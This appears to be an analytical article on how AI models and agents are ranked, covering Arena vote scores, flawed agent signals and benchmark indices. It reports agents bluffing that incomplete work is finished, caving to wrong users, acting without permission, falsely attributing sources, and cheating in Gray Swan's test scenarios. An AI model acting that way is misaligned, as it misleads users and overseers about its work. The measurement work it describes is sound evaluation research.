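In December 2025, Grok 4.1 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.5 on general prompts but far behind on expert ones. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from January 2026, Grok placed between 6th and 21st across eight rankings, depending on the category, while Opus 4.5 stayed between 1st and 7th.

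Scores aren't always further apart on harder subjects, however. In early September, they were as close together in Arena's coding category, which covers chat prompts about code, as in the overall ranking. IT之家 lists Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 with 1552 points each and Fable 5 with 1551.

The web development ranking was completely different. Fable 5.1 had 1762 points and Fable 5 had 1629, a gap that corresponds to winning 68% of votes. Arena ran Fable 5.1 at maximum effort and Fable 5 at a lower setting, which explains part of the gap. The same change in effort raised Claude Opus 5's score by 27 points. The early scores may also have been too high. By mid-November, GPT-6 Astra had dropped from 1797 to 1764 as it received more votes, and Fable 5.1 had fallen out of the top ten, where the lowest score was 1743. Even so, the gap is probably still well over 50 points.

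Two things could explain why web development separates models that coding prompts don't. Building a whole website is a bigger job than answering a typical question about code, so a model can fail in more ways. Websites are also easier to judge. A voter can open both sites and click the buttons, whereas someone who gets two blocks of code in a chat may vote on how clear the explanation is without running either.

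The votes alone can't show which reason matters more. Researchers could test this directly by sampling several hundred battles from the coding category, running the code in both answers, and counting how often people voted for the program that worked. If voters nearly always chose the working program, the tie between Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 would mean that both can handle what people ask. If they often chose the broken one, the tie would be weak evidence about coding ability.

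In ordinary chat, models with very different prices can now win votes at similar rates. In Arena's September text ranking, GLM-5.3-flash scored 1475 points and Fable 5 scored 1506. By Arena's measure, GLM-5.3-flash cost $0.21 per million tokens and Fable 5 cost $40. The scores imply that Fable 5 would win only about 54% of votes against a model that costs less than a hundredth as much. Much weaker models do fall behind. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b scored 1317, so it should win about a quarter of its contests with Fable 5.

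Benchmarks may also exaggerate the progress. Labs know which test results people will compare, and some questions leak into training data. Benchmarks also concentrate on difficult tasks that many users never have. Mowshowitz expects that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. This fits both Arena's text ranking, where Opus 5.5 was three points ahead, and the benchmarks, which consist largely of difficult tasks.

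The ties are probably due mainly to easy prompts and partly to voters' difficulty in spotting errors. The differences between models mostly remain when people use them for larger jobs in web development, but they should disappear there too if benchmarks were simply inflated.

### Measuring what agents do

Votes are harder to collect when a model works as an agent, because few people want to supervise two agents doing the same job for an hour and then read both results. Arena (2026) therefore based the agent ranking it launched in June on what happened while one agent worked for one user.

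The tasks are varied. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Of these, 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% were research and 9.1% were creating documents. Three quarters of sessions used at least one tool.

At launch, Arena combined five measurements, which it calls signals.

| Signal | What counts in the agent's favour | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" | The user's clicks |
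| Praise versus complaint | The user praises the work more often than complaining about it | The user's messages |
| Steerability | The agent fixes a mistake after the user points it out, and the user accepts the fix | The user's messages |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands after one fails | Error messages from the computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never tries to use a tool that doesn't exist | The list of available tools |

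The first three signals still depend on what the user thinks. If an agent writes a report with an invented figure and the user approves it, the task counts as a success. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". It also found that agents that push back against a user usually sound firm but soon give way. If the user is wrong, giving way could earn the agent praise and make the work worse.

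Arena can't simply compare average results for each model, because people with harder jobs might choose more expensive models and make those models look worse. It avoids this by assigning the main model at random. Each model then gets a similar mix of users and tasks, and any remaining difference in results should come from the model itself. For each signal, Arena calculates

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result across all models, counted equally

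Suppose users approve 60% of tasks with model A, 50% with B and 40% with C. The average is 50%, so A's effect is +10 points, B's is 0 and C's is −10. Arena gives the three models equal weight in this average, even if A handled far more tasks than the others. Arena then averages each model's effects over all the signals and calls the result "net improvement". It gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking reflects changes in the agents.

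In mid-November Fable 5.2 led with a net improvement of 27.4%, and Opus 5.5 was second with 19.1%. Fable's figure averages effects on quite different things, so it doesn't mean that Fable finished 27% more tasks. It also depends on which other models are in the ranking. If several labs released excellent agents, the average would rise and Fable's net improvement would fall, even if Fable hadn't changed.

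Random assignment makes this a much better comparison than a plain table of success rates, because any difference in a signal comes from the model. The signal may still not measure good work.

### Two signals that rewarded mistakes

Arena had to fix two of its five signals within about four months because both rewarded agents for recovering from errors but not for avoiding them.

The steerability signal originally measured only how well an agent responded after a user corrected it. Suppose agent A needs correcting in 10 of 100 turns and fixes 9 of those mistakes, while agent B needs correcting in 2 of 100 and fixes one. A would score 90% and B 50%, even though B needed far fewer corrections. According to Arena, the newest models needed fewer corrections than others, and the old score didn't reflect this. Since 30 September, Arena has assessed every turn it can judge, so B would also get credit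 for the 98 turns that needed no correction. Repeated corrections count more heavily than a single one that the agent resolves immediately.

The bash signal had the same fault. Bash is a program that runs typed commands, and Arena counted how many commands an agent needed to recover after one failed. An agent that made no errors had no recoveries to count, so it got no credit for its clean record. Any later command that worked also counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the failure, such as listing the files in a folder after failing to install a program.

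Arena's rules for spotting failures were unreliable too. They flagged searches that worked but found nothing, and missed errors inside chains of commands. On 12 October Arena renamed the signal "bash reliability" and began counting failures per command. An LLM judge now decides what counts as a failure. LLM judges tend to favor their own answers, but this should matter less here than in a contest over style, because whether a command worked is mostly a factual question.

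Many models changed places after the second fix. Arena explained both changes publicly and promised to recalculate scores for earlier dates, which lets outsiders see how much the definitions affected the scores. But anyone who chose an agent in August partly for its steerability may have picked one that made more mistakes.

Almost any measure of behaviour could have a similar problem. For example, counting file downloads could reward agents that split their work into many files. The weakness of votes is easier to understand, because most people know that voters can like a wrong answer. A badly defined measure of behaviour looks objective, and its fault may be visible only to someone who works through an example.

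### Where Fable 5.2's lead comes from

Arena revised its definitions again on 18 November and introduced separate indices for different kinds of agent work. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers about 1.06 million sessions and 69 models. The table compares Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on this index and in the two rankings based on votes. The effort settings vary slightly between rankings, and scores can't be compared across them.

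| Arena ranking | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, by votes | 1503 | 1506 | −3 |
| Web development, by votes | 1824 | 1819 | 5 |
| Coding Index for agents | 1487 | 1380 | 107 |
| Task completion alone, within the Coding Index | 1338 | 1334 | 4 |

The two models are practically tied on votes, but Fable is far ahead on the Coding Index. It leads by only 4 points on task completion, where the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than both. Fable's lead on the index must therefore come almost entirely from the other signals in it, which are praise, steerability and bash reliability.

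How much that lead is worth depends on which of the three it comes from. If Fable makes fewer failed commands and needs fewer corrections, a programmer saves time on every job. If users mostly praise it more, the index is again measuring the preferences that Arena was trying to get beyond. Fable cost a median of $33.11 a task and took about an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus. Someone who only needs the job done would have little reason to pay the difference.

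Wang, Wang and colleagues built Computer Agent Arena, a site for head-to-head comparisons of computer-use agents, which operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. They report that, for these agents too, fixed benchmarks diverge substantially from users' evaluations.

### Two measures of misconduct

An agent can finish a job in a way its user would not have allowed. Arena's Alignment Index measures three kinds of failure in real sessions: actions without permission, false attribution, and claims to have done work that the agent didn't do. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring of the 27 models.

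In early December the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That puts Grok near the bottom of this ranking, although the same model is near the top of another ranking of good conduct.

Both results could be correct. Gray Swan chooses its scenarios to test for cheating, while someone who asks an agent to format a spreadsheet gives it little reason to cheat. Suppose only one real session in 200 gives the agent a strong reason to cheat. Arena's 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model, so each model would have about 17 such sessions. An agent that cheats in half of them would cheat about eight times, and one that cheats in 1% of them would probably never cheat. More common failures, such as careless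 claims about finished work, could easily outweigh that difference in the index.

The two organisations also look for different things. Cheating on a task can mean exploiting a flaw in how somebody checks the result, without deleting a file or lying about a source. Misconduct is easier to detect in a scenario the tester built than in a stranger's project, where nobody knows in advance what an honest result would look like.

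For someone who reads everything the agent produces, it is more useful to know how often the agent fails in ordinary sessions. Gray Swan's result is more useful to a company that lets agents work unsupervised, with targets to meet and access to its systems, because those agents will more often have incentives to misbehave and nobody will be watching.

### When a benchmark index ties two models

Combined benchmark scores, like vote totals, can hide differences between models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. But Hong reports that in Epoch AI's November test on its own work, which staff graded by hand against their standard for employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

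An index combines many tests into one number, so a model that is better at mathematics can tie with one that is better at writing reports. Most of the tests also have answers that a program can check, whereas Epoch AI's graders could mark a report down for missing the main finding. This was a common fault, and the models also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

The hand grading reflects the standards of only one research group, and a law firm or a design studio might have ranked the two models in the opposite order. But the graders were experts judging work they would have had to use themselves, so they had much better reasons to look for errors than a visitor to Arena has.

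The models were poor judges of the same work and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, one success that the averages did not show.
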